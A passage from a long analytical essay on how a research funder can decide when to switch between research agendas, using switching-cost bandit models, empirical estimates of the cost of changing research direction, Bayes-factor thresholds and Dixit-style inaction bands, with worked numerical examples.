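5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible costs and probabilities, and note which changes alter the first decision.

The method also works in two cases where the index theorem fails: when switching costs depend on both the old and the new agenda, and when beliefs about an idle agenda change as other groups publish. Each case only adds entries to step 2.

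Suppose the incumbent yields 0.4 a year, β = 0.9 and every move costs 1. The rival has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, it yields nothing until its first result, which has an even chance of arriving each year, and from that year on it yields 1 a year. If it is unsound, it never yields anything. A year without a result therefore makes the rival less likely to be sound but does not rule it out.

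If the rival currently has probability p of being sound, the first result arrives this year with probability p/2, and the rival is then worth 10. One more year on it is worth

10 × p/2 + 0.9 × (1 − p/2) × (the value of next year's best choice).

Going back to the incumbent is worth 4 − 1 = 3. After enough fruitless years, going back must be the better choice, so the calculation starts from the bottom of this table and works up:

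| Fruitless years so far | Chance that the rival is sound | Value of continuing | Value of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.40 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 4.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 3.52 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 3.11 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 2.91 | 3 |

Moving to the rival is worth 5.40 − 1 = 4.40 and staying with the incumbent is worth 4, so the funder should move. It should then return to the incumbent after four fruitless years. If returning were free, it would be worth 4 instead of 3, and the funder should return after three fruitless years.

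The two-index rule also favours moving here. The rival's switching index is 0.532 and the exact threshold is an incumbent yield of 0.462, so the rule errs only if the incumbent's yield is between 0.462 and 0.532. Asawa and Teneketzis's result about timing also holds. After one fruitless year, the rival's continuation index is still 0.667, well above 0.532, so the funder need not reconsider yet.

The funder can do a calculation like this by hand because the incumbent's yield is known and the rival can produce only one kind of good news. Otherwise the funder needs a computer. Suppose each year of work on an agenda counts as either a success or a failure, and the funder plans for thirty years. If the state includes which agenda is in use, two uncertain agendas give about 93,000 states and three give about 5.8 million, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Ten give about 470 trillion, so a funder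 with that many options would have to use the two-index rule, at least to reduce the list to two or three.

The two-index rule is therefore most useful as a filter. Because it understates the cost of trying a speculative rival, a funder whose current agenda has a known yield can safely discard any rival whose switching index is below that yield. If one or two rivals remain, the funder can then solve the smaller problem exactly.

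### Agendas that wear out

A funder may leave an agenda because the easiest results are gone, as well as because of bad news. Hongler and Dusonchet (2004), in *Optimal hysteresis for a class of deterministic deteriorating two-armed bandit problem*, studied two arms that deteriorate predictably with use and described the optimal policy in terms of switching curves.

A switching curve is a line on a chart whose axes show the states of two arms. Without a switching cost, a single curve separates the states in which the first arm is better from those in which the second is. A switching cost splits this into two curves, one for leaving each arm. Between them, the chooser stays with its current arm.

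The gap between the curves prevents frequent switching. Suppose two new agendas each yield 1 in their first year and lose a tenth of their yield with every year of work on them. If moves were free, the funder should always work on the fresher agenda, and would change at least every second year. Suppose instead that a move costs 0.5 and β = 0.9. An untouched agenda then has a switching index of 0.726. Under the two-index rule, the funder works on the first agenda for four years, while its yield falls from 1 to 0.729, and moves when another year would yield only 0.656.

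In later work, Hongler and Dusonchet developed a rule with two indices per project for the general problem with set-up costs or delays. They tested it on deteriorating arms, where they could calculate the optimal schedule for comparison.

### Paying to keep an agenda alive

In all these models, an idle agenda costs nothing to keep and remains available indefinitely. In practice, a funder that wants the option of returning to an agenda may have to keep paying specialists who would otherwise leave, or maintain unused equipment. In *Keeping Your Options Open*, Forand (2015) studied a decision-maker that must either pay to maintain each idle project or discard it for good.

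Forand found that it can be best to try the less promising project first. In a three-period example, a good project succeeds with probability 0.4 in each trial and a bad one never does. A success is worth 1 and ends the search, each trial costs 0.06, and there is no discounting. Project A has a 45% chance of being good. Give project B a 31% chance. Three plans are then worth considering:

| Plan | Value with no upkeep cost | Value with upkeep of 0.015 a period |
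|---|---|---|
| Discard B and try A three times | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Try A twice with B in reserve, then try B | 0.224 | 0.197 |
| Try B once with A in reserve, then discard B and try A twice | 0.221 | 0.206 |

When upkeep is free, the chooser should start with the better project and hold the other in reserve. That plan becomes expensive once upkeep has a price, because the chooser may have to maintain B for two periods. Trying B first requires upkeep for only one period and still gives B a chance. For these numbers, it is the best plan when upkeep costs between about 0.005 and 0.020 a period. Above that, the chooser should discard B at once. (Forand reports that with upkeep of 0.015, holding B in reserve is best for some values of B's chance of being good. The paper's own payoff formulas give no such values.)

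The same pattern appears in Forand's general model, where time is continuous. If the chooser works on the less promising project, it works only on that project for one last period, then discards it before returning to the better one. An observer who overlooked the upkeep costs would think the chooser was working on the wrong project. As with switching costs, no index is optimal, because the value of maintaining one project depends on the others.

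Upkeep can also be a way to avoid the re-entry cost. In the earlier example, with an incumbent yielding 0.45 and a rival that one year of work settles, moving was a mistake, worth 4.205 against 4.5 for staying. Suppose the funder could keep the incumbent's team together during the trial year for a payment of m, and then go back to it at no further cost. Moving would be worth

−1 + 0.3 − m + 0.9[0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5] = 4.835 − m.

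The trial would then be worthwhile for any m below 0.335, or about four months of a fully successful agenda's output.

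## Measuring the cost of changing research direction

All these rules need a value for c, and the best choice can depend heavily on it, as the example of the one-year rival showed. Studies of how researchers move report results in dollars and citations, not years of output. A funder therefore has to estimate c from its components and use the studies as a check.

### What to count

As before, c₂ is the cost of starting the rival and c₁ the cost of re-entering the incumbent.

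| Component | What to count | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Output lost while staff learn the new area | c₂ |
| Staff and tools that cannot move across | The cost of replacing them for the rival | c₂ |
| Gap before the first results | The delay | c₂, or a later start to the rival's rewards |
| Harm to grantees | Work that the field loses when the funding stops | an exit cost, added to c₂ |
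| Re-entry | All the same items, for a return to the incumbent | c₁ |

Suppose an organisation has ten researchers. Seven of them work at half speed for six months while they learn the new area. The other three leave, and their posts stay empty for six months until people who already know the area replace them. The organisation loses 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.325 years of its output, or about four months.

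A funder can easily count the gap before the first results twice. If the funder already assumes that the rival's rewards start a year late, c₂ should not include that year as well.

Some resources can be moved to new work with almost no loss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model. Within a week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Laboratory equipment and expertise are much harder to redirect.

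Harm to grantees is the hardest part of the switching cost to estimate. Naked Capitalism (2026) quotes a survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) after the government cut and delayed grants. More than a quarter had laid off members of their laboratories, and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Courts reversed some of the cuts, but only 35% of the affected researchers said their government funding was fully restored by the end of 2025. Even restoring all the funding would not have reassembled the teams, so this damage also raises the re-entry cost. A single funder that leaves with notice should do less harm than these sudden cuts across a whole field. Grantees who find other support or move to the rival agenda are not a loss to the field, so this estimate should exclude them.

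The switching cost c excludes money already spent on the incumbent, because that money is gone whether the funder stays or leaves, and counting it would be the sunk-cost error. Anything it bought that is still useful, such as a dataset, is already included in the incumbent's expected yield.

### What scientists must be offered to move

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make biomedical scientists change topic. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a particular subject. Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics of two texts to score how closely each request matched each scientist's earlier publications. He then estimated how the match and the money offered affected scientists' decisions to apply, accounting for the number of competitors each scientist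 could expect.

Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of a working version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that changing direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

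One standard deviation is not a large change of topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The team's typical next project and the projects one standard deviation nearer and further are all about viruses, and two of the three are vaccine studies in rhesus monkeys. A move between two AI safety agendas could easily be larger, though there is no reason to expect the scale to carry over from virology.

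This estimate measures the cost of moving, but it is not c. The extra $1 million pays for research, so dividing it by a laboratory's yearly budget does not give the years of output lost by switching. The estimate also covers everything that makes scientists reluctant to move. Myers lists equipment, of which single pieces often cost more than $100,000, along with habits of thought, social influences and preferences for certain kinds of work. A scientist who dislikes a new topic may need a large grant to take it up, even if they would be good at it.

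The fourfold increase is also an increase in expected funding. The American Council on Science and Health puts the chance of winning one of these targeted grants at about one in five. If scientists care only about the expected amount, raising that chance to four in five would have the same effect as quadrupling the grant. A safety funder that makes a researcher a firm offer may therefore already be providing most of the inducement.

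Myers's results are subject to selection effects too. NIH staff told him that they use these requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics are probably ones scientists like less than average. That would make moving look more expensive than it usually is. Political pressure on NIH may bias the results the other way, since Congress tends to ask for research on diseases where the scientific opportunities are good.

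Another selection effect concerns who responds. Myers also estimated how productive the resulting grants were, and found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. This doesn't show that moving makes anyone more productive, but a funder can still use the selection effect. If it announces money for the rival and lets researchers apply, it will tend to attract those who can move easily, including some who already work on the rival. Most of its own switching cost is then the harm to the people it stops supporting. An organisation that reassigns its permanent staff can't select people this way and bears the full cost of retraining them.

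### How far the new work falls short

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measures how changing research direction affects the resulting work. It compares the journals each new paper cites with those its authors had cited before. A pivot of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. For patents, it makes the same comparison using technology classes. A paper counts as high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

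The share of high-impact papers was 7.4% among those with the smallest pivots and 2.2% among those with the largest. This penalty appeared in nearly all fields and has grown over the past five decades. Larger pivots were also less likely to lead to a publication, so comparing only published papers probably understates the loss.

Selection could explain the penalty, since researchers may leave an area because their work there is going badly, in which case their next papers would have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues found the penalty even when they compared papers by the same researcher, which rules out fixed differences in ability but not a temporary decline in the researcher's work. They therefore also looked at events outside the researchers' control. When a journal retracted a paper that other researchers had built on, those researchers moved further from their earlier work and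 the impact of their papers fell. COVID-19 drew many scientists from other areas, and papers on it also had less impact the further they were from their authors' previous work.

This makes it likely that moving causes a good part of the gap, but it's unclear how much. A retraction also removes some of the knowledge that researchers were relying on, which would hurt them even if switching costs were zero.

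Citations are an imperfect measure of output as well. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the same research, praises the data but suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questions measuring distance by journal instead of by field. If work in a new area takes longer to gain recognition, early citation counts will make the penalty look too large. A newcomer to an area may also get fewer citations for equally good work because nobody there knows them, which hurts the researcher but matters much less to a funder that wants the results.

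### What cheap moves are worth

*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) is the closest of these studies to a bandit model. It covers a $1.3 billion NIH programme in which laboratories worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins between 2000 and 2015. Each protein was a project and each experimental attempt a trial. The records contain 335,553 projects and 961,260 trials, of which 98% failed. Zhuo concentrated on the four largest laboratories, which ran 85% of the trials.

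There were too many projects to find the best policy by working backwards, so Zhuo assumed that each laboratory gave every possible trial a score made up of its expected payoff and a bonus for exploring. The bonus is largest for projects the laboratory knows little about and shrinks as the laboratory tries them. Zhuo estimated the size of the bonus from the laboratories' decisions. The fitted model reproduced each laboratory's total output to within 10%.

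Zhuo then ran the model without the bonus, so the laboratories always chose whatever looked best at the time. Their output fell by 51% and their citations by 57%.

These figures measure the value of exploring, not the cost of moving or a selection effect. A laboratory that turns from one protein to the next keeps its staff, equipment and methods, so c is close to zero. The four laboratories each averaged 35 trials a day, and 71% of all projects in the data had only one trial. A safety funder with a handful of agendas that each take years to judge cannot expect gains on this scale. The study does show how much researchers can lose when switching costs are high in a field where most attempts fail.

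Zhuo's model includes a term that resembles a re-entry cost. It lets a laboratory discount a project according to how long it has been idle, as a stand-in for forgetting and for knowledge that stays with one researcher. Zhuo rejected a model without such an effect for all four laboratories. But the term describes how the laboratories chose, and they may have had other reasons to neglect old projects. Zhuo recommends an open database of what researchers have tried, including failures. Such a database would make it easier to return to an agenda after its original team has gone.

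### Converting a citation gap into years of output

The pivot penalty is the easiest of these findings to convert because it already concerns the results of research. If we measure output by the share of papers that are high-impact, output is 70% lower after the largest pivots (2.2% instead of 7.4%).

The other input is how long the shortfall lasts. Suppose it shrinks in equal steps and disappears after three years, so that the team loses 70% of its output in the first year, two-thirds of that in the second and one-third in the third. With β = 0.9,

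c = 0.70 × (1 + 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.81 × 1/3) = 0.70 × 1.87 = 1.3.

The switching cost is about sixteen months of a fully successful agenda's output. But the three years are a guess, and the calculation assumes that moving causes the whole gap. The next table varies these assumptions. Its last column converts c into c(1−β), the yearly margin that a rival agenda of known yield must offer to justify a switch.

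| Size of the move | Part of the gap that moving causes | Duration of the shortfall | c | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (5% high-impact) | half | one year | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Largest | half | fades over three years | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Largest | all | fades over three years | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Largest | all | three full years | 1.90 | 0.19 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost twelve. For a funder whose agenda yields 0.80 a year, the yield a rival agenda would need to justify switching ranges from 0.82 to 0.99, depending on the estimate. The published evidence therefore supports a switching cost of between two months and two years, and the funder has to narrow that range using what it knows about its own case. A team that studies the inner workings of neural networks and takes its tools and skills to a neighbouring agenda probably belongs near the top of the table, while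 a group of mathematicians who start training large models belongs further down.

The organisation's own history may be the best guide. If it has changed direction before, it can compare its staff's output in the two or three years after the change with their output in the years before. One or two such cases are weak evidence, but they involve the people and the kind of work in question.

The figures in the table already include retraining, so the funder should not add it again. The funder should add harm to grantees and the time that posts stand empty, which the figures leave out.

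A speculative rival needs different treatment because the calculation assumes that there is output to lose. If the rival proves unsound, even an experienced team would have produced nothing. The inexperienced team's handicap is that it takes longer to find out whether the rival is sound. For the rival with a 0.3 chance of being sound, extending the trial from one year to two lowers the index as much as a starting cost of about 0.44 would. It is cleaner to model slow learning as a longer trial and keep c₂ for everything else.

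### Whether AI agents make moving cheaper

These estimates come from data on research done mostly without AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If agents can do much of what a newcomer has to learn, the estimates are too high for decisions made now.

The best figures come from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

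Moving to a new agenda involves rewriting code and learning to judge which questions matter and which results to trust. Agents help with these two tasks to very different degrees.

There is good evidence that agents save researchers time when they work with new code and tools. OpenAI reported in September that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Navigating unfamiliar software is a large part of what slows newcomers down, and agents now do much of it. But the time saved depends on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

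Agents may also lower the re-entry cost. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* describes scientists using agents to modernise research software, much of which began as code that a small team wrote to accompany a paper. An agenda idle for some years leaves behind this kind of code. The report also calls long-term stewardship essential, so somebody still has to maintain the modernised software.

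The evidence on judgement is weaker and more mixed. High-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produced between January and August, and people still set the research priorities. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The cost of acquiring judgement may therefore also fall, but later.

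OpenAI's success rates are also a poor measure of how much agents help researchers move to a new field, because the people who delegated these tasks mostly knew their area. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. Newcomers to a field are less likely to notice when an agent has gone wrong, so they may benefit less from the same tool. A better test would compare newcomers with and without agents.

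The number of workweeks OpenAI counted as safety and alignment work grew by 77% from January to September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI links this growth to new hires, staff who shifted into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. This shows that an organisation can redirect a lot of labour within months when it has a pressing reason. However, c depends on how productive the staff who moved were in their first months, which the workweek count doesn't measure.

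Making it easier to change research direction may not lead scientists to do so more often. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The study compares papers and fields, so it can't show whether AI made any given scientist less willing to change direction. AI may simply be most useful where there is already plenty of data, and scientists in those fields may adopt it first. Still, the study suggests that AI agents can increase the returns from a scientist's current agenda as well as lower the switching cost.

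It is best for a funder to estimate the two parts of the cost separately. Suppose a move used to take six months, with three spent on code and three on acquiring judgement. If agents cut the coding time to one month but don't shorten the time needed to acquire judgement, c falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Even if agents did all the coding instantly, c would still be 0.25. A general rise in productivity doesn't change these figures, because c is measured in years of output, although each lost month would have produced more research.

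The same progress in AI may also change the discount factor. At β = 0.9, the fall in c lowers the margin that a rival of known yield must offer from 0.050 to 0.033 a year. But if the funder also concludes that it has five years left to influence events instead of ten, β falls to 0.8 and the margin rises to 0.067, so the funder should be slower to switch than it was before c fell.

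## How strong the evidence must be

A funder that has estimated its switching cost must still decide how sure it needs to be about a rival agenda before switching. That depends partly on how it could learn more. If only the funder's own work can show whether the rival agenda is sound, switching is also how it finds out. If other groups will soon find out anyway, the funder can keep its current agenda and read their results.

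### From a cost to a probability

Suppose the incumbent is certain to yield 0.5 a year, β = 0.9, and every switch, including a return, has a cost of 1. One year of work on the rival is enough to learn its value. These inputs are invented, so the thresholds below only illustrate the method.

For a funder that can learn about the rival only by moving, staying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the rival is sound, moving is worth 10 − 1 = 9, a gain of 4. If it is unsound, the funder pays 1 to move, gets nothing for a year and pays 1 again to return. Moving is then worth −1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 2.6, a loss of 2.4. If p is the probability that the rival is sound, moving is better when 4p > 2.4(1−p). The odds, p/(1−p), must therefore exceed 2.4/4 = 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 37.5%.

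If moves were free, the gain would be 5 and the loss only 0.5, which is the incumbent's output for the year. The odds would then have to exceed 0.1, which is a probability of 9.1%. Solving Banks and Sundaram's tie formula for p gives the same two figures.

Suppose other groups will settle the question within a year, whatever the funder does. The funder can then move now or wait for their answer. If the rival is sound, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so moving now gains only 0.4. If it is unsound, a funder that waits never moves and gets 5, so moving now still loses 2.4. Moving now is therefore better only if the odds that the rival is sound exceed 2.4/0.4 = 6, a probability of 85.7%. With free moves, the gain and the loss are both 0.5, and the threshold is 50%.

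| How the funder can learn about the rival | Moves are free | Each move costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only by moving | 9.1% (odds 0.1) | 37.5% (odds 0.6) |
| From others, within a year | 50% (odds 1) | 85.7% (odds 6) |

The switching cost multiplies the required odds by six in both rows. For an incumbent yielding a, the threshold odds when only moving reveals the answer are

(1−β)(a + c(1+β)) / (1 − a − c(1−β)),

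and when others will reveal it, the first factor, 1−β, disappears. That factor doesn't contain c, so the cost raises both thresholds in the same proportion. (Both formulas assume that the incumbent is worth returning to if the rival fails.) With a switching cost of two months' output, the odds needed would be 1.7 times higher than with free moves, and with a cost of two years' output they would be 14 times higher.

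Most real cases lie somewhere between the two rows. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, modelled a chooser who can study one project while backing another, with free moves. If the incumbent yields a and a sound rival yields 1, the chooser should move when the probability that the rival is sound exceeds

(r + n(1−α))a / (r + n − nαa).

Here r is the yearly discount rate, n is the yearly rate at which conclusive news arrives under full attention, and α is the share of attention that must go to whichever project the chooser is backing. With a = 0.5, n = 1 and r = 0.105 (which matches β = 0.9), the threshold is 8.7% if the chooser can learn nothing about the rival from outside, 15.7% if it can learn at a tenth of full speed, and 50% if it can learn at full speed.

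Lizzeri and colleagues also prove that a chooser with any ability to learn about a project it isn't backing eventually ends up on the better project, while one that learns only about its current project can stay on the worse one forever. A funder therefore has reason to keep someone reading the rival's papers even when it has no plans to switch.

Another funder's trial has a similar effect. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), a player's next choice reveals whether its earlier trials succeeded, so the longer it has been trying a project, the less an observer gains by running its own trial. Suppose a good project gains as much per period as a bad one loses and succeeds in half its trials, and the discount factor is 0.9. By the paper's formula, the observer needs a 15% probability that the project is good to start its own trial if the other player has run none, 24% if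 it has run one and 32% if it has run two. The threshold approaches 50% as the other player runs more trials, but if every funder waits for another's results, nobody tests the project.

### Evidence as a multiplier of odds

A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the rival is sound than if it is not. The odds that the rival is sound after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the Bayes factor (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*). So if a switching cost makes the required odds six times higher, the required Bayes factor is also six times higher, whatever the funder believed at first.

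The starting belief does determine how large the Bayes factor must be in absolute terms. For a funder that begins by giving the rival a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the figures are:

| How the funder can learn about the rival | Bayes factor needed, free moves | Bayes factor needed, each move costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only by moving | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| From others, within a year | 9 | 54 |

A required factor of 0.9 means the funder could move at once, even after seeing evidence slightly unfavourable to the rival. On the scale Kass and Raftery recommend, a factor of 5.4 is "positive" evidence and 54 is "strong". These labels describe only the evidence, and whether it is enough depends on the stakes. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if that evidence makes the odds of guilt at least 1,000 to 1.

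A threshold calculated from costs can also be low. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) calculates when a company should launch a product change that it is testing on some of its customers. In its example, launching has a one-off cost of 50, the benefits last for 52 periods, and a Bayes factor of 0.42 is enough to launch. The evidence can lean against the change because launching costs little relative to its potential benefits. The threshold would reach 1 if the one-off cost were about 101.

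To estimate a Bayes factor for a research result, the funder compares how likely the result was under each hypothesis. Suppose an experiment would succeed 80% of the time if the rival is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. One success has a Bayes factor of 4. Two independent successes have a combined factor of 16, and three have a factor of 64, which would meet the highest threshold in the table. Two successes that rely on the same doubtful measurement provide little more evidence than one.

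Selective reporting greatly weakens the evidence. If the rival's supporters ran five such experiments and reported only that at least one had worked, the Bayes factor would fall from 4 to about 1.5, because at least one success is almost certain if the rival is sound and 67% likely if it is not.

Statistical significance is a poor substitute for this calculation. In an ordinary two-sided test, a result that barely reaches the 5% level has a Bayes factor of at most 6.8, and closer to 3 under realistic assumptions about effect size. One such result would not justify a move for the funder that starts at 10%, unless the switching cost were much less than a year's output.

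### Why a shorter horizon raises the bar

At β = 0.8, the expected horizon is five years instead of ten. If the funder can learn only by moving, the threshold is 16.7% when moves are free and 60.5% when each move costs 1.

A shorter horizon leaves less time to benefit from a sound rival but hardly changes the loss from an unsound one. With the switching cost included, the gain falls from 4 to 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, while the loss is 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.3. The odds needed therefore rise from 0.6 to 2.3/1.5 = 1.53.

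| Expected horizon | Only by moving, free moves | Only by moving, cost 1 | From others within a year, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (β = 0.95) | 4.8% | 21.4% | 84.5% |
| 10 years (β = 0.9) | 9.1% | 37.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 years (β = 0.8) | 16.7% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

The last column barely changes because a funder that could wait for others gains at most a one-year advantage by moving early, however long the horizon. With an expected horizon of two years, the gain from a sound rival is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so even certainty that the rival is sound would not justify a move.

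Funders who expect advanced AI soon have fewer years in which to recover the switching cost and make up for a failed trial. If switching were free, the model would give them some reason to leave a mediocre agenda sooner, because each year spent on it is a larger share of the time left. Short timelines favour a new agenda only if it yields results much sooner than the current one, or if the current one will yield little in the time left.

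A fixed end date works the same way, except that the required gain rises as the date approaches. *The Challenger* (2025) studies when a company should replace a working machine-learning model with one that uses a new source of data. The company can switch for a one-time cost, discard the new model for good or keep collecting data. Without discounting, switching is worthwhile only if the net gain per period times the number of periods left exceeds the one-time cost. A cost of 1 therefore requires a yearly gain of more than 0.1 with ten years left and more than 0.5 with two years left.

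A deadline can also lower the threshold if it ends the learning but not the benefits. In the product-testing example, the company must decide after ten rounds of data but benefits long afterwards. Its threshold stays roughly constant for six rounds and then declines, because there is less and less to gain by waiting. For a funder, a grant renewal date is this kind of deadline, while the date when the research stops mattering is not, because it ends the benefits.

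### The value of waiting

Suppose the rival has an even chance of being sound and others will settle the question within a year. With β = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per move, waiting for the answer is worth (8.6 + 5)/2 = 6.8, moving now is worth (9 + 2.6)/2 = 5.8, and staying forever is worth 5. A funder that compared only moving now with staying forever would move, and would give up an expected value of 1, equal to a full year of a successful agenda's output.

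Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, deferring loses 0.4 if the rival is sound, and the information prevents a loss of 2.4 if it is not.

The funder may have to pay for the information. Suppose nobody else is working on the rival, and a small pilot study would take a year. It comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the rival is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. From an even chance, a positive result raises the probability to 80%, at which moving is worth 7.72. A negative result lowers it to 20%, and the funder stays, which is worth 5. Commissioning the pilot is therefore worth

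0.5 + 0.9 × (7.72 + 5)/2 = 6.22,

before its price. That is 0.42 more than moving now, so the funder should be willing to pay up to five months of a fully successful agenda's output for it. If the rival already had a 90% chance of being sound, the same pilot would be worthless, because even a negative result would leave the probability at 69%, and the funder would move anyway.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies this comparison to significance tests by weighing how much a follow-up study is expected to improve the decision against what the study costs. If more data were free, no result would be significant enough to justify acting without them. As the follow-up becomes more expensive, the required significance level becomes less strict, and above some cost it is best to act on whatever the first study suggests.

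The best-known model of waiting concerns firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that can pay to enter a market and pay to leave it, while the price of its product follows a random walk. An idle firm owns an option to become active, and an active firm owns an option to become idle. The best policy consists of two trigger prices. The firm enters when the price rises above the upper trigger, P_H, and leaves when it falls below the lower one, P_L. If V₁ is the value of being active and V₀ the value of being idle, k the entry cost and l the exit cost, the triggers satisfy

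V₁(P_H) − V₀(P_H) = k and V₁(P_L) − V₀(P_L) = −l.

At each trigger, the two value curves must also have the same slope, because otherwise the firm could do better by acting slightly earlier or later.

In Dixit's base case, running the firm costs 1 a year, entry costs 4 and exit is free. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. A firm that expected today's price to last forever would enter above 1 + 0.025 × 4 = 1.10 and leave below 1.00. With uncertainty, it enters above 1.47 and leaves below 0.77. An idle firm stays out at prices that would cover all its costs, because the price may fall. An active firm keeps operating while losing up to 23% of its running costs, because leaving now might mean paying 4 to come back.

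Even small costs produce a wide band between the two triggers. When the entry cost k is small, the triggers in this example are about (6σ²k)^(1/3) apart, where σ is the volatility. An entry cost of 0.04, or two weeks' running costs, still leaves them about 0.13 apart. Cutting the entry cost by a factor of 100 narrows the band only to about a fifth of its former width.

The cube root arises because the time a randomly moving price takes to wander a distance h grows with h², while the amount a firm in the wrong position loses per year grows with h. The total loss therefore grows with h³, and at the edge of the band it must be about as large as the switching cost. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) developed approximations of this kind to explain why hysteresis matters even when decisions are almost reversible. *Re-interpreting the Failure of Foreign Exchange Market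 Efficiency Tests* (Baldwin, 1990) applied the result to currency traders. In one of its examples, cutting the transaction cost to a tenth only halves the band.

A funder's beliefs about an agenda have two triggers as well. Take a funder that is already backing the speculative agenda and could return to the one yielding 0.5. Returning is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If only its own work can settle the matter, one more year is worth p + 0.9[10p + 4(1−p)], which exceeds 4 as long as p is above 6.25%. The same kind of comparison gives the other lower trigger in this table:

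| How the funder can learn about the speculative agenda | Leave it below | Start it above |
|---|---|---|
| Only by backing it | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| From others, within a year | 14.3% | 85.7% |

The inaction band is the range between the two triggers. If moves were free, it would shrink to a single point, at 9.1% in the top row and 50% in the bottom row. A funder that starts the agenda at exactly 37.5% and can learn only by backing it should leave again only after seeing evidence against the agenda with a Bayes factor of 9.

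The analogy with prices is imperfect because a belief, unlike a random walk, settles as evidence accumulates. Once there is little left to learn, waiting has little value, and the decision comes down to comparing yields and switching costs. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the theory to a much broader class of processes than random walks. The band still tends to widen as the sunk cost rises, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the process. A funder should therefore not assume that more uncertainty always justifies more patience.

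### The inaction band as a hypothesis test

Many researchers already use significance tests to decide when the evidence against a view is strong enough to abandon it. In *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests*, Cohen, Henckel and colleagues (2018) showed that when switching costs are small, the best inaction band is a confidence interval, so deciding whether to switch amounts to running a two-sided test.

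In one model, someone acts on a working estimate of an unknown quantity while new data move the best current estimate away from it. Changing the working estimate has a switching cost c. Leaving it unchanged causes a loss of Γx² per unit of time, where x is the gap between the two estimates and Γ measures how much errors matter.

The optimal band balances the two costs. Suppose the person switches whenever the gap reaches b in either direction, and let Σ be the variance per unit of time of changes in the best estimate.

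1. The gap takes b²/Σ on average to reach the edge of the band, so switching costs cΣ/b² per unit of time.
2. Inside the band, the average squared gap is b²/6, so the average loss from acting on an outdated estimate is Γb²/6.
3. The sum of the two is smallest when b⁴ = 6cΣ/Γ.

In their simplest case, the unknown quantity is constant and the noise has a variance of 1. Then √Σ equals the square of the standard error, and the rule is to switch when

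|best estimate − working estimate| / standard error > (6c/Γ)^(1/4).

The left side is the usual test statistic and the right side is the critical value. (The paper's main text has a 2 instead of the 6 because of a sign error in a second derivative. Its appendix has the 6, and the fourth root is the same in both.) The null hypothesis is the view the person is currently acting on, whereas in most research it is that there is no effect.

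The exponent is one fourth, not one third as in Dixit, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. Small gaps therefore cause almost no loss, so the person tolerates them for longer.

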